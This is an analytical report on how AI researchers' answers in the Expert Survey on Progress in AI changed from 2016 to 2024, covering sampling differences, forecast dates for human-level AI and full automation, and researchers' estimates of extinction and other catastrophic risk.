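# Changes in AI researchers' survey answers since 2016, and what caused them

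## The survey series and what can move its results

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is a series of questionnaires about the future of artificial intelligence. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, sent them in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 to researchers who had recently published at the field's main conferences. It asked nearly the same questions each time: when machines will be able to do particular jobs, when they will be able to do all jobs, how quickly progress might go after that, and how good or bad the result could be for humanity.

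The surveys' main forecast is the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that year as 2061 in the 2016 round, 2060 in the 2022 round and 2047 in the 2023 round. It is 2042 in the 2024 round, whose results came out only in September 2026, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. Answers about catastrophic risk also changed, but at different times.

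The survey answers may well have changed because AI researchers changed their minds, most of them in the year after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. But a survey average can also move for other reasons, and the four rounds differ in who received the questionnaire and how many of those people answered.

### The four rounds

AI Impacts lists everyone who published at selected venues in the preceding year, looks for their email addresses and writes to each person individually. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine learning conferences. In 2023 AI Impacts added three more conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), which made the invitation list several times longer.

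| Round | Fielded | Authors invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 | two venues, some 1,600–1,700 people | 352 | about 21% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | two venues, some 4,300 people | 738 | about 17% |
| 2023 | 5 to 24 October 2023 | six venues, around 20,000 people | 2,778 | 15% |
| 2024 | December 2024 | six venues, 19,874 addresses | 2,052 replies, 1,580 analysed | 10% |

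The response rates for 2016 and 2022 are commonly cited approximations, and the invitation counts in those two rows are the number of respondents divided by the rate. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of October 2025, Grace describes the 2016 rate only as somewhat higher than that of 2023. For 2023, she gives a response rate of 15% and 20,000 invitations, but 2,778 respondents out of 20,000 would be 14%, so the 20,000 is presumably rounded up.

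The 10% response rate in the 2024 row is based on the 2,052 replies that Portfolio reports. AI Impacts then found that it had invited some people by mistake and removed their replies, which left 1,580. The results therefore exclude nearly a quarter of the people counted in the response rate. If mistaken invitations made up a similar share of the 19,874, the rate among the intended authors was still about 10%. A smaller share would mean a lower rate, and a larger share a higher one.

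AI Impacts' page for the 2024 round, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, describes that round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time. This can't be right, because AI Impacts' survey the year before had 2,778 respondents. The page lists no later round, so in October 2026 the newest answers in the series were 22 months old.

The software also shows most questions to only a random 5% to 50% of respondents, to keep the survey to about 15 minutes. The headline figures therefore rest on fewer answers than the table suggests. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about machines doing every task, and 774 answered the one about machines doing every occupation.

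### Two milestones and two ways of asking about them

Those two questions define the milestones that matter most here. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives once "unaided machines" can do every task better than people can, and at lower cost. Full automation of labor (FAOL) arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable once "unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers".

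Both questions come with the same instructions to ignore anything for which being human is itself the advantage, such as sitting on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption." Surgery therefore counts as automatable if someone could build a machine that would operate better and more cheaply than a human surgeon, even if no hospital ever buys it.

The two questions are presented differently. Only the HLMI question asks respondents to assume that human science continues without major negative disruption. The FAOL question comes at the end of a short sequence, in which respondents first say when machines could take over the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then name an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated, and finally give a date for all occupations. Forecasts for the two milestones have been more than half a century apart in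 every round, even though one would expect them to nearly coincide, since an occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks.

For either milestone, AI Impacts uses three points from each respondent to draw a curve of how that person's probability rises over the years. It has two ways of asking for the points, and it randomly assigns each respondent one of them for the whole survey.

The HLMI question had two framings in 2016, illustrated here with an invented respondent's answers. In the fixed-probabilities framing, the questionnaire gives her probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%, and she writes how many years it will take to reach each. She answers 8, 25 and 58 years. In the fixed-years framing, it gives her times, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and she writes the probability that HLMI will have arrived by each. She answers 15%, 39% and 85%.

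These answers express the same opinion, because all six numbers lie on a single curve, a gamma distribution with a mean of about 30 years. A gamma distribution is a standard way of describing waiting times, and it starts at zero and has a long tail to the right. AI Impacts fits a curve of this type to each person's answers, averages the curves of all respondents, and finds the year in which the average reaches 50%. In the fixed-years version, the respondent's answers show only that her probability reaches 50% somewhere between 20 and 50 years out. The figure of 25 years comes from the fitted curve.

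In each of the first three rounds, the fixed-years half of the sample gave a later date than the other half. The sample was split at random, so the two halves would have given about the same date if real people were as consistent as she is. The headline date combines both halves.

### New respondents in every round

ESPAI is a repeated cross-section, meaning that each round draws a new sample from whoever is in the population at the time. This design is good at showing what researchers in the field think now and how that compares with earlier views, but it can't show by itself whether any individual has changed their mind.

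Some made-up numbers show how far apart those two things can be. Suppose that half the authors in one round work in a subfield where everyone expects HLMI in 2040, and the other half in a subfield where everyone expects it in 2080. The average date is 2060. By the next round the first subfield has grown to four fifths of all authors, and the average is now 2048. The forecast has dropped by twelve years, about as much as the real one did between 2022 and 2023, and nobody has changed their mind about anything. (For simplicity this averages dates; AI Impacts averages curves, but the point carries over.)

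The example is contrived, and a real field would hardly turn over that fast in fourteen months, but its membership does change. Each invitation list consists of people who published in the preceding year, so students join it with their first paper, and others leave it when they stop publishing or move to an employer that keeps its research private. Even if every invited author answered, the 2024 round would not have questioned the same people as the 2016 round.

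The average can also stay flat while many researchers change their views, if they revise in opposite directions or if newcomers' answers offset the revisions of more experienced researchers. The average barely moved between 2016 and 2022, but thousands of researchers could each have changed their minds in that time, some towards earlier dates and some towards later ones.

A panel would settle this, because it questions the same people again. With two answers from each person, one can count how many changed their answer, in which direction and by how much. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the accuracy of predictions, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. It regularly questions AI scientists, economists, people in industry and policy, and forecasters with strong track records. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers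 from June and August 2025 with answers from April and May 2026, and reports that panelists expect a larger impact from AI than they did nine months earlier. This comes much closer than any ESPAI result to showing that the same people changed their minds.

Panel members drop out, perhaps the bored or sceptical ones first, and those who know they will face the same question again may follow the subject more closely than their colleagues do. A panel from 2016 would also exclude everyone who entered the field later, which in machine learning is most people.

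AI Impacts presumes that some people have taken ESPAI more than once, so the data would include a small, unplanned panel of repeat respondents. The published comparisons, however, are between whole samples. Analysts can make these samples more comparable by limiting them to similar respondents, such as authors from the two original conferences in both rounds. This controls only for the differences they have thought to measure.

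### The date and the distance to it

A forecast has a date (the calendar year in which the probability reaches 50%) and a horizon (the number of years from the survey to that date). The two are equivalent within a single survey, but they change by different amounts between surveys conducted in different years, because each horizon is counted from the year of its own survey.

In 2016 the forecast date for HLMI was 2061, 45 years away. In 2022 it was 2060, and Grace and colleagues give the horizon as 37 years. (Subtraction gives 38; the difference is presumably rounding.) Over six years, the date moved one year earlier while the horizon shrank by about eight years, mostly because six years had passed. The same change in forecasts therefore looks much larger when reported as a horizon than as a date.

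The predicted date is a better guide than the horizon to whether opinion changed, because someone whose beliefs stay the same will keep naming roughly the same year. Portfolio reports that the horizon fell from 45 years to 18 between 2016 and 2024. Eight years of that 27-year fall are due to the passage of time, so the predicted date moved 19 years earlier.

Respondents may not have a particular calendar year in mind. In the fixed-probabilities framing they answer with a number of years, which AI Impacts then converts to a calendar year. A researcher who always thinks HLMI is about 25 years away would give the same answer in 2016 and 2022 and consider her view unchanged, but her date would move from 2041 to 2047. If most of the field thought this way, the aggregate date would have moved later by about a year per year, but it didn't between 2016 and 2022.

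Even a forecaster who learns nothing except that HLMI hasn't arrived yet would move her date slightly later. The invented respondent, with her 50% point in 2041, gives HLMI about a 6% chance of arriving within the first six years. If it hasn't arrived by 2022, she has to spread that 6% over the remaining years, which moves her 50% point back by about a year and a half, to some time in 2042. The effect is small for forecasts this long, but it means that a date that stays the same over six years reflects a slight shift towards earlier arrival.

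### Six things that can move a headline figure

When the date differs between two rounds, one or more of the following has happened:

- Researchers who would have qualified for both rounds now believe something different.
- Different people answered, because the population, the invitation list or the willingness to reply changed.
- The questions changed, or people took the same words to mean something else.
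- The analysts cleaned, fitted or averaged the answers in another way.
- The random draw happened to bring in more people with early dates, or fewer.
- Time passed, which shortens every horizon and slightly delays the date for anyone who has had no other news.

Chance is the easiest of these to check, at least for the large change between 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues compared the two years' forecast horizons among people given the fixed-probabilities framing, using Yuen's test, which sets aside the most extreme answers before comparing averages. A difference that large would turn up by chance about once in ten thousand tries (p = .0001). The one-year change in the forecast from 2061 to 2060 is much too small to interpret, with 352 respondents in one survey and 738 in the other.

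AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the 2023 round as a rerun of the earlier two with almost all questions identical. The exceptions that Grace mentions in the FAQ are additions and small edits to task descriptions. But the same wording can mean different things to respondents in different years. For example, "unaided machines" may have suggested something different in 2016 than it did in 2023 to someone who had been using chatbots.

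Processing the answers differently changed the 2022 round's result by one year, from 2059 in the original report, which Portfolio still uses, to 2060 in the journal paper, but it can make a much larger difference. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against summarizing the forecasts with a single year. It instead proposes reporting a 20% chance by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103, that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible.

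Several causes can also act at once. ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about the dangers of AI appeared between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Events like these could have persuaded researchers that HLMI was nearer. They could also have made some people more willing to answer a survey about the future of AI and others tired of the topic, and they could have changed what respondents imagined when they read the question. All three effects would show up in the same thirteen-year change in the forecast.

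## How forecasts of AI progress changed

AI Impacts has asked researchers more than once about several dozen milestones, from folding laundry to automating every job, and the forecast dates didn't all change in the same way. Between 2016 and 2022, the date by which researchers gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving hardly changed, while the dates for many other milestones moved later. Between 2022 and 2023, some dates moved decades earlier and others hardly changed.

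The table gives the dates for the two broadest milestones, with the horizon in brackets.

| Forecast | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 (9 years) | 2029 (7 years) | 2027 (4 years) | – |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 (45 years) | 2060 (37 years) | 2047 (24 years) | 2042 (18 years) |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 (20 years) | 2050 (28 years) | 2037 (14 years) | – |
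| FAOL, 50% chance | 2136 (120 years) | 2164 (142 years) | 2116 (93 years) | 2098 (74 years) |

The dates for the first three rounds come from Grace and colleagues, and the 2024 dates come from Portfolio, which reports only the 50% dates. The 2016 date for FAOL is 2136 in the main text of the journal paper and 2138 in a table in its appendix.

### High-level machine intelligence

The year by which researchers gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved thirteen years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey round, and another five years earlier in the fourteen months after it.

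The forecast time until HLMI fell enough between 2022 and 2023 to outweigh the difference between the two ways of asking. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities half of the sample put HLMI 17 years away and the fixed-years half put it 34 years away. Both forecasts were shorter than the 37 years that Grace and colleagues found for the two halves combined in 2022.

In the 2016 survey, respondents as a group gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025. The 10% date moved to 2029 in the 2022 survey and to 2027 in the 2023 survey. From 2016 to 2023, it moved two years later, while the 50% date moved fourteen years earlier.

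Some of the delay in the early dates comes from time passing without HLMI, which delays early dates more than late ones. For the invented respondent from the previous section, six years without HLMI delay the 10% date by two and a half years, from 2024 to 2026. That is a year more than the delay in her 50% date, because most of the probability she had placed on an early arrival fell within those six years. In the actual surveys, the 10% date moved four years later between 2016 and 2022. If the real curve were shaped like hers, the passage of time would account for more than half of that change.

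The gap between the 10% date and the 50% date has also narrowed, from 36 years in 2016 to 31 in 2022 and 20 in 2023. Respondents as a group placed 40% of their probability between 2025 and 2061 in the 2016 survey, and between 2027 and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

### Full automation of labor

The FAOL date moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and another 18 years earlier in 2024. The 2023 date is only 20 years earlier than the 2016 date, so the size of the change depends heavily on which year is used as the starting point.

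The early FAOL figures come from few respondents. The question drew 97 responses in 2016 and 202 valid ones in 2022, compared with 774 in 2023. If the 2022 group happened to include a few more sceptics than usual, that would exaggerate both the rise from 2016 to 2022 and the fall from 2022 to 2023. The 10% date also moved later and then earlier, but it comes from the same people's answers, so it isn't separate evidence. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall from 2022 to 2023, though, and the 2024 date is earlier than any of the previous three.

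The forecast dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) have also moved closer together. They were 75 years apart in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap.

### Individual tasks

Most forecasts in ESPAI concern tasks much narrower than HLMI. In 2023 AI Impacts asked about 39 tasks, including transcribing accented speech in a noisy room, beating the fastest human runners over five kilometres with a two-legged robot, and writing a novel or story good enough for the New York Times bestseller list. A task counts as feasible once one of the best-resourced AI labs could get a machine to do it within a year, whether or not any lab chooses to. Each respondent was asked about four tasks, which gave about 250 forecasts per task.

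Thirty-two of the tasks had the same wording in 2022 and 2023. The 50% date moved earlier for 21 of them and later for 11, and on average it moved one year earlier.

The changes had a standard deviation of 2.0 years around that average. Grace and colleagues report a standard error of 0.18 years for the average, but a standard deviation of 2.0 over 32 tasks gives a standard error of about 0.35. They may have divided the average change of 1.0 by the square root of 32, which gives 0.18, instead of dividing the standard deviation. With the corrected figure, and treating the tasks as independent, the average is still nearly three standard errors from zero. Forecasts for the tasks moved earlier overall, but by very little compared with the forecast for HLMI.

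The paper's appendix gives the change for each milestone between 2022 and 2023, but only for the fixed-probabilities half of the sample. These figures are differences between average horizons, calculated without the most extreme answers. About fourteen months passed between the two surveys, so if a horizon shortened by 1.2 years, the predicted calendar date stayed the same.

| Milestone | Change in horizon, 2022 to 2023 |
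|---|---|
| All occupations (FAOL) | 37.5 years shorter |
| The occupation each respondent named as among the last | 31.7 years shorter |
| AI researcher | 21.8 years shorter |
| Every task (HLMI) | 12.5 years shorter |
| Writing a bestselling novel or story | 6.1 years shorter |
| Surgeon | 5.9 years shorter |
| Answering factual questions that have no settled answer | 5.0 years shorter |
| Retail salesperson | 3.5 years shorter |
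| Proving publishable mathematical theorems | 0.1 years longer |
| Truck driver | 0.1 years longer |
| Assembling any LEGO set from its instructions | 0.4 years longer |
| Working out the physical laws of a virtual world | 3.5 years longer |

Of the 32 tasks, the forecast for the bestseller shortened the most, and the forecast for the virtual world lengthened the most. Most of the others changed by less than three years. Only seven of the 32 differences are statistically significant at the 5% level, so the ranking of individual tasks isn't very reliable.

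Forecasts for language tasks clearly moved more than forecasts for games, though someone else might group a few of the tasks differently. Eleven of the 32 tasks involve reading, writing, translating, speaking or answering questions, and their forecast horizons shortened by 2.7 years on average. Seven involve playing games, such as Go, poker and StarCraft, and their horizons shortened by 0.8 years. Since fourteen months had passed between the surveys, the forecast dates moved about a year and a half earlier for the language tasks and slightly later for the games.

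The horizon for theorem proving didn't change in this half of the sample, even though the horizon for HLMI, which should include proving theorems, fell by more than twelve years. In the preprint of their paper, Grace and colleagues give the 2023 forecasts as 22 years for publishable theorems, 24 years for HLMI, and 27 years for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. These forecasts can be consistent, since human mathematicians haven't solved those open problems either, and a machine could be better than people at everything people do without solving them. But they leave only two years between machines that prove publishable theorems and HLMI.

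### The same tasks in 2016

However, Grace and colleagues report that, compared with 2016, forecasts moved later for 15 of 18 tasks that AI Impacts had asked about that year and earlier for 3.

It isn't entirely clear which surveys these counts compare. The sentence before them refers to the predictions of 2022 and 2023 together, but the results in the appendix compare only 2022 with 2023. The predicted date for each of the 15 tasks may therefore have been later than in 2016 in both newer surveys or in just one. The number of tasks is also puzzling. The preprint describes all 32 as having been in the 2016 survey, apart from minor edits to their descriptions, whereas the journal paper counts 18. The edits may have made the other fourteen unsuitable for comparison, though neither version gives this as the reason.

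Still, 15 out of 18 is a lopsided result. Disappointing progress may explain some of it, but dates can also move later because AI Impacts kept every task from 2016 on the list, whether or not it thought machines could already do it. Suppose researchers in 2016 expected machines to manage a task by 2020, and machines managed it in 2019. In 2022, the lowest answer a respondent who knows this can give is "zero years", which AI Impacts would convert to 2022. Respondents who don't know will give later dates. The forecast then moves at least two years later, even though the task became feasible a year earlier than expected.

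This affects near-term tasks most, because their forecast dates pass first. It hardly affects forecasts as distant as the one for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which in 2016 was 45 years away. The share of tasks whose forecast dates moved later is therefore a poor measure of disappointment with AI progress, at least when we don't know which tasks machines could already do.

### Occupations

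Before answering the FAOL question, respondents forecast automation dates for four occupations, which fall between the tasks and the broad milestones. Grace and colleagues report that the forecasts for all four moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Compared with 2016, however, the newer rounds gave later dates for truck drivers, surgeons and retail salespeople, and an earlier date only for AI researchers.

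The forecast for truck drivers can't have changed much between 2022 and 2023. Among respondents given fixed probabilities, the predicted number of years got very slightly longer, so the calendar date moved more than a year later. Any fall in the combined forecast came either from the other half of the sample or from a difference in method, since the combined forecast uses whole probability curves while the appendix compares average answers.

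The forecast time until AI researchers' own job is automated fell by nearly 22 years in the same half of the sample, far more than for any of the other three occupations. Researchers may be best informed about their own job, because they can see which parts of it software already does, and many of them probably started using chatbots to write code between the two surveys. But experts can also be the last to accept that a machine could do their job, and the 2023 answers contain some evidence of this. When respondents named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, they chose computing and mathematics most often, with 91 answers, ahead of the sciences with 77, healthcare with 56, management with 49, and the arts, entertainment and media with 39.

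The forecast for automating the occupation of AI researcher fell a lot but was still surprisingly late. In 2023 respondents expected machines to be able to conduct a machine learning study and write it up for a leading conference in 19 years, and to solve a famous open problem in mathematics in 27. They expected surgery to become automatable later than that, and the occupation of AI researcher later still. This put the automation of their own job after HLMI, when machines would be better than people at every task. The forecast for FAOL was also later than the one for HLMI, by a wider margin.

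### How fast things are going

ESPAI also asks respondents which area of AI they have worked in longest, and whether it advanced faster in the first or the second half of their time there.

| Faster progress in | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the second half | 67% | 56% | 60% |
| the first half | 10% | 18% | 17% |

In every round, a majority of researchers said progress in their own area was speeding up. The majority was largest in 2016, when the forecast date for HLMI was latest, and it grew by only four percentage points between 2022 and 2023, when that date moved thirteen years earlier. If researchers had moved the date mainly because their own area had sped up, the majority would probably have grown more.

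This result is limited evidence, for three reasons. Respondents could say whether progress was faster but not how much faster, so someone who saw a slight acceleration in 2022 and a dramatic one in 2023 would give the same answer twice. The periods being compared are also short, and they shift with each survey. The median respondent had worked in the area for five years, so in 2023 the second half of that time began around the spring of 2021, and a good part of it was over before the 2022 survey. Finally, the answers cover only a respondent's own area, so a computer vision researcher could have seen nothing unusual there in 2023 and still been astonished by language models.

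A related set of questions allows a forecast that doesn't require anyone to think about HLMI at all. Respondents estimate how much of the distance to human-level performance their area has covered since they started working in it. Someone who has worked on speech recognition for five years and thinks it has covered a fifth of the distance in that time would, at the same speed, need another twenty years. Grace and colleagues did this calculation for everyone in the 2023 sample, and the median projection was 19 years. (The formula they print, time divided by the fraction covered, gives the total time from when the respondent started, which in this example is 25 years. They compare their 19 years directly with forecasts counted from 2023, so presumably they mean the time remaining.)

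The 19 years is close to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI and far from the 93 years they gave for FAOL. The projection assumes a constant speed, but most respondents thought progress was accelerating, so it should be too long for an individual area. It is much less clear how the areas add up to HLMI. Some are methods, such as reinforcement learning, and machines might come to do every task without most of these methods getting close to human level. Other areas are abilities, but the abilities that AI researchers work on don't cover everything people do for a living. The calculation suggests that the 2023 survey's date for HLMI roughly matched the progress researchers thought they were seeing in their own work. It can't show whether the 2022 survey's date was out of line, because the paper gives the projection only for 2023.

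### After HLMI

While researchers' forecasts for HLMI moved earlier, their views about what would follow it hardly changed. ESPAI includes three questions about an intelligence explosion, the idea that AI systems that do research will improve AI itself and so make progress accelerate rapidly.

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI researchers rated how likely this argument is to be broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, they will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI, and within five years this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast. The median answer in all three years was "about even chance", meaning 41% to 60%.

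Respondents also estimated the probability that technological progress worldwide would speed up dramatically after HLMI arrives. In all three rounds, the median was 20% for the first two years and 80% for the first thirty. The remaining question was about AI vastly better than humans at all professions. The median probability of this within two years of HLMI was 10% in every round. Within thirty years, it was 50% in 2016 and 60% in both later rounds.

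All of these time limits count from the arrival of HLMI, so a respondent can forecast HLMI much sooner without changing any of the three answers. Going by these medians, researchers in 2023 expected HLMI much sooner than those in 2022 did, but they gave roughly the same three answers and so didn't expect a more abrupt transition once it arrived.

Medians can hide a lot of disagreement, and more recent interviews showed some. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 leading researchers from AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They largely agreed that AI agents would get better at coding, then at mathematics and eventually at AI development itself, but disagreed about what would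 happen next. The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at the leading AI companies.

Twenty-five interviews are too few to extend the ESPAI series to 2025, and researchers who call a risk severe may not think it likely. But the difference between academics' and company researchers' views matters when interpreting a survey like ESPAI, because it surveys people who publish.

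### Distance and timing

Between 2022 and 2023, the long-range forecasts moved closer by many more years than the near-term ones: 48 years for FAOL, 13 for HLMI and one for the average task. But a task that is eight years away can't move 13 years closer, so it is fairer to compare the share of the remaining time that respondents removed. Both forecasts should be counted from 2023 so that the passage of time doesn't count as a change.

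| Forecast | Years remaining on the 2022 date | Years remaining on the 2023 date | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance | 6 | 4 | 33% |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 37 | 24 | 35% |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 27 | 14 | 48% |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 141 | 93 | 34% |

In three of the four forecasts, the remaining time fell by about a third. The 33% for the earliest date is very approximate, since rounding to whole years makes a big difference when only six are left. But the time until the 50% dates for HLMI and FAOL fell by almost exactly the same proportion, even though the changes in years were very different. The proportions were close again in 2024, when the remaining time fell by 22% for HLMI and 20% for FAOL.

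If all respondents kept the same estimate of the work left but decided the field would get through it one and a half times as fast, the remaining time would fall by a third. Respondents may not have thought about it this way, and a group average can shrink in proportion without any individual doing so. But because the two forecasts shrank by a similar proportion, the 48-year fall for FAOL needs no explanation separate from that of the 13-year fall for HLMI.

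The task forecasts don't fit this as well. Taking a third off forecasts of six to nine years would bring them two to three years closer, but the average task moved by only one year. Tasks that machines could already do may account for part of the difference, since their dates can't move earlier than the year of the survey. Apart from that, researchers revised their forecasts for specific, nearby achievements by less than their forecasts for HLMI, even as a proportion. That would be strange if they had arrived at the HLMI date by working through the tasks one by one.

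The changes were just as uneven over time. In the six years between the 2016 and 2022 rounds, the 50% date for HLMI moved by only one year, while the 10% date for HLMI and both dates for FAOL moved later, even though OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model that could write passable prose and simple code on request, in 2020. ChatGPT came out during the fourteen months to October 2023, and over that period all four dates moved earlier, most by more than a decade.

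## How answers on risk and safety research changed

The date by which researchers expected HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, but they became more worried about what AI might do. The share of respondents who wanted society to give AI safety research more priority rose from about half to more than two thirds. In the 2023 survey, respondents expected HLMI much sooner, but support for safety research had hardly changed and the average probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome had fallen.

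### The long-run impact of HLMI

Since 2016 AI Impacts has asked respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and to judge its overall long-run effect on humanity. Respondents divide 100% probability among five outcomes: extremely good (for example, rapid growth in human flourishing), on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad (for example, human extinction).

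| Answer | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, median | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Extremely good, mean | 27% | 24% | – |
| Extremely bad, median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Extremely bad, mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| Respondents giving "extremely bad" at least 10% | – | 48% | 38% |

The answers were more pessimistic in 2022 than in 2016. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), the average respondent gave the two bad outcomes a combined probability of 31%, up from 23%, and the two good outcomes 50%, down from 57%.

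Most of that change may have come late in the period. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in a survey of 524 authors from the same two conferences. Grace and colleagues report that the median was still 20% for an extremely good outcome and only 2% for an extremely bad one. But Zhang and colleagues had changed the definition of HLMI and reworded many questions, and AI Impacts warns that much of the 2019 data isn't directly comparable with its own.

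Between 2022 and 2023 the mean probability for "extremely bad" fell back to its 2016 level, and the share of respondents giving it at least 10% dropped by ten percentage points. With 559 answers in 2022 and 2,704 in 2023, the standard error of that drop is 2.3 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it. The average probability of extreme outcomes, good and bad together, fell slightly, so respondents moved towards the middle of the scale rather than back to optimism. More than a quarter of the 2022 respondents gave up partway through, which may also account for some of the change.

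The median for "extremely bad" stayed at 5% throughout because respondents tend to give round numbers. In 2022, 48% of respondents gave 10% or more, and if that share had been slightly over half, the median would have been about 10%. In 2023 the share was 38%, and another 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, so the median was again 5%. An unchanged median is therefore weak evidence that opinion stayed the same.

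Respondents also disagree a great deal with each other, and many seem uncertain themselves. In 2023, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Among the pessimists, 59% gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance. Almost two thirds of all respondents thought both extremes were possible.

### Extinction and disempowerment

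A respondent might call an outcome extremely bad if it killed everyone, but also if it led to a long dictatorship. Grace (2022) writes that the level of badness in the long-run question seemed ambiguous in retrospect, so she added two questions that mention extinction directly. AI Impacts added another in 2023, and each respondent gets one of them at random:

- The general version asks for the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".
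- The control version asks for the probability that this will happen because humans can't control advanced AI systems.
- The 100-year version is the same as the general one, but limited to the next 100 years.

All three cover outcomes besides extinction, such as a future in which people survive but permanently lose any say in what happens to them.

| Version | Median in 2022 | Median in 2023 | Median in 2024 |
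|---|---|---|---|
| General | 5% (149 answers) | 5% (1,321 answers) | 10% |
| Control | 10% (162 answers) | 10% (661 answers) | – |
| 100-year | not asked | 5% (655 answers) | – |

The 2024 median comes from Portfolio, which also gives a mean of 18.3% for the general version of the question. The mean for that version in 2023 was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). That study also put an adapted form of the question to an audience at Harvard University, whose mean answer before the event was 50.5%. The audience had chosen to attend, which probably explains part of the difference, but the wording and date also differed.

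The direct question produced much higher answers than the question about long-run impact. In 2023 its mean answer was 16.2%, compared with 9% for the long-run question, and 47% of respondents gave at least 10%, compared with 38%. The long-run answers should be the higher ones, because extinction is only one of the ways HLMI could turn out extremely badly. Respondents also answer the long-run question on the assumption that HLMI exists, which should raise their answers further. Differences between respondents can't explain the gap, because everyone was assigned both kinds of question and AI Impacts chose at random which version of the extinction question each person got. The long-run answers may be lower because respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, leaving less for the worst one. Because the two questions produce such different answers, a figure from one shouldn't be compared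 with a figure from the other to show a change over time.

People who had thought more about the subject tended to give higher probabilities of extinction. In 2023 the median was 9% among those who had given it "a lot" or "a great deal" of thought, and 5% among those who had given it little or very little. The median was also higher among people with undergraduate degrees from Asia (10%) than among those with degrees from Europe or North America (5%). For the long-run question, one appendix table in the paper by Grace and colleagues shows a much larger difference by amount of thought, with 71% of those who had thought a lot putting the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of the others. But the next table gives a median of 5% for what seems to be the same group, and the two tables can't both be right.

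### Why the median doubled

The median on the general version rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. A small change in the answers can double the median, so this doesn't necessarily mean that researchers became twice as worried.

Suppose 100 researchers answer the question. In the first year, 35 of them say 1%, 18 say 5%, 22 say 10% and 25 say 50%. The median is 5%, because the 50th and 51st lowest answers are both 5%. The next year, four people go from 5% to 10% and everyone else gives the same answer. Now only 49 answers are below 10%, so the median doubles to 10%. The mean rises from 15.95% to 16.15%.

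The share of these imaginary researchers who say 10% or more rises from 47% to 51%, and the real share rose by about the same amount. In 2023 the real share was 47% for the general version of the question, 51% for the control version and 41% for the 100-year version, which averages to 47% of 2,637 people when weighted by the number of answers. For 2024, Portfolio reports that 51% of 1,489 people across the three versions gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, on the Czech technology site SMARTmania, also gives a median of 10% for the 2024 answers.

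The standard error of the difference between the two pooled shares is 1.6 points. The rise of four or five points is therefore small but probably real, as long as AI Impacts used the three versions in similar proportions in both years. The actual mean for the general version rose by two points, more than in the example, so the change can't have consisted only of a few people going from 5% to 10%.

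Clustering on round numbers may also explain an oddity in the 2022 results. The control version's median was twice as high, although it should have been lower because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggests that the difference could be noise, since different people answered the two versions, or that respondents may have found the more specific story easier to picture and therefore more likely (the representativeness heuristic). Grace adds that the median was very near the divide between 5% and 10%.

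Sampling noise alone could explain the 2022 result. If 47% of the whole field would have answered 10% or more, a random sample of 149 people would still have a median of 10% about a quarter of the time. The larger 2023 samples are also inconclusive. The share answering 10% or more was again higher for the control version, at 51% compared with 47%, but that difference is only 1.7 times its standard error.

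The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% to 10% between 2016 and 2022, but this probably also overstates how much their views changed. The mean fell only from 27% to 24%.

### Nearer dangers

In 2023 AI Impacts also began asking how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. Respondents gave the highest ratings to harms that already exist in some form. The table shows the share of respondents who chose "substantial" or "extreme" concern.

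| Scenario | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% | 83% |
| AI systems manipulate public opinion on a large scale | 79% | 77% |
| Dangerous groups use AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% | 69–72% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% | 69–72% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% | 69–72% |

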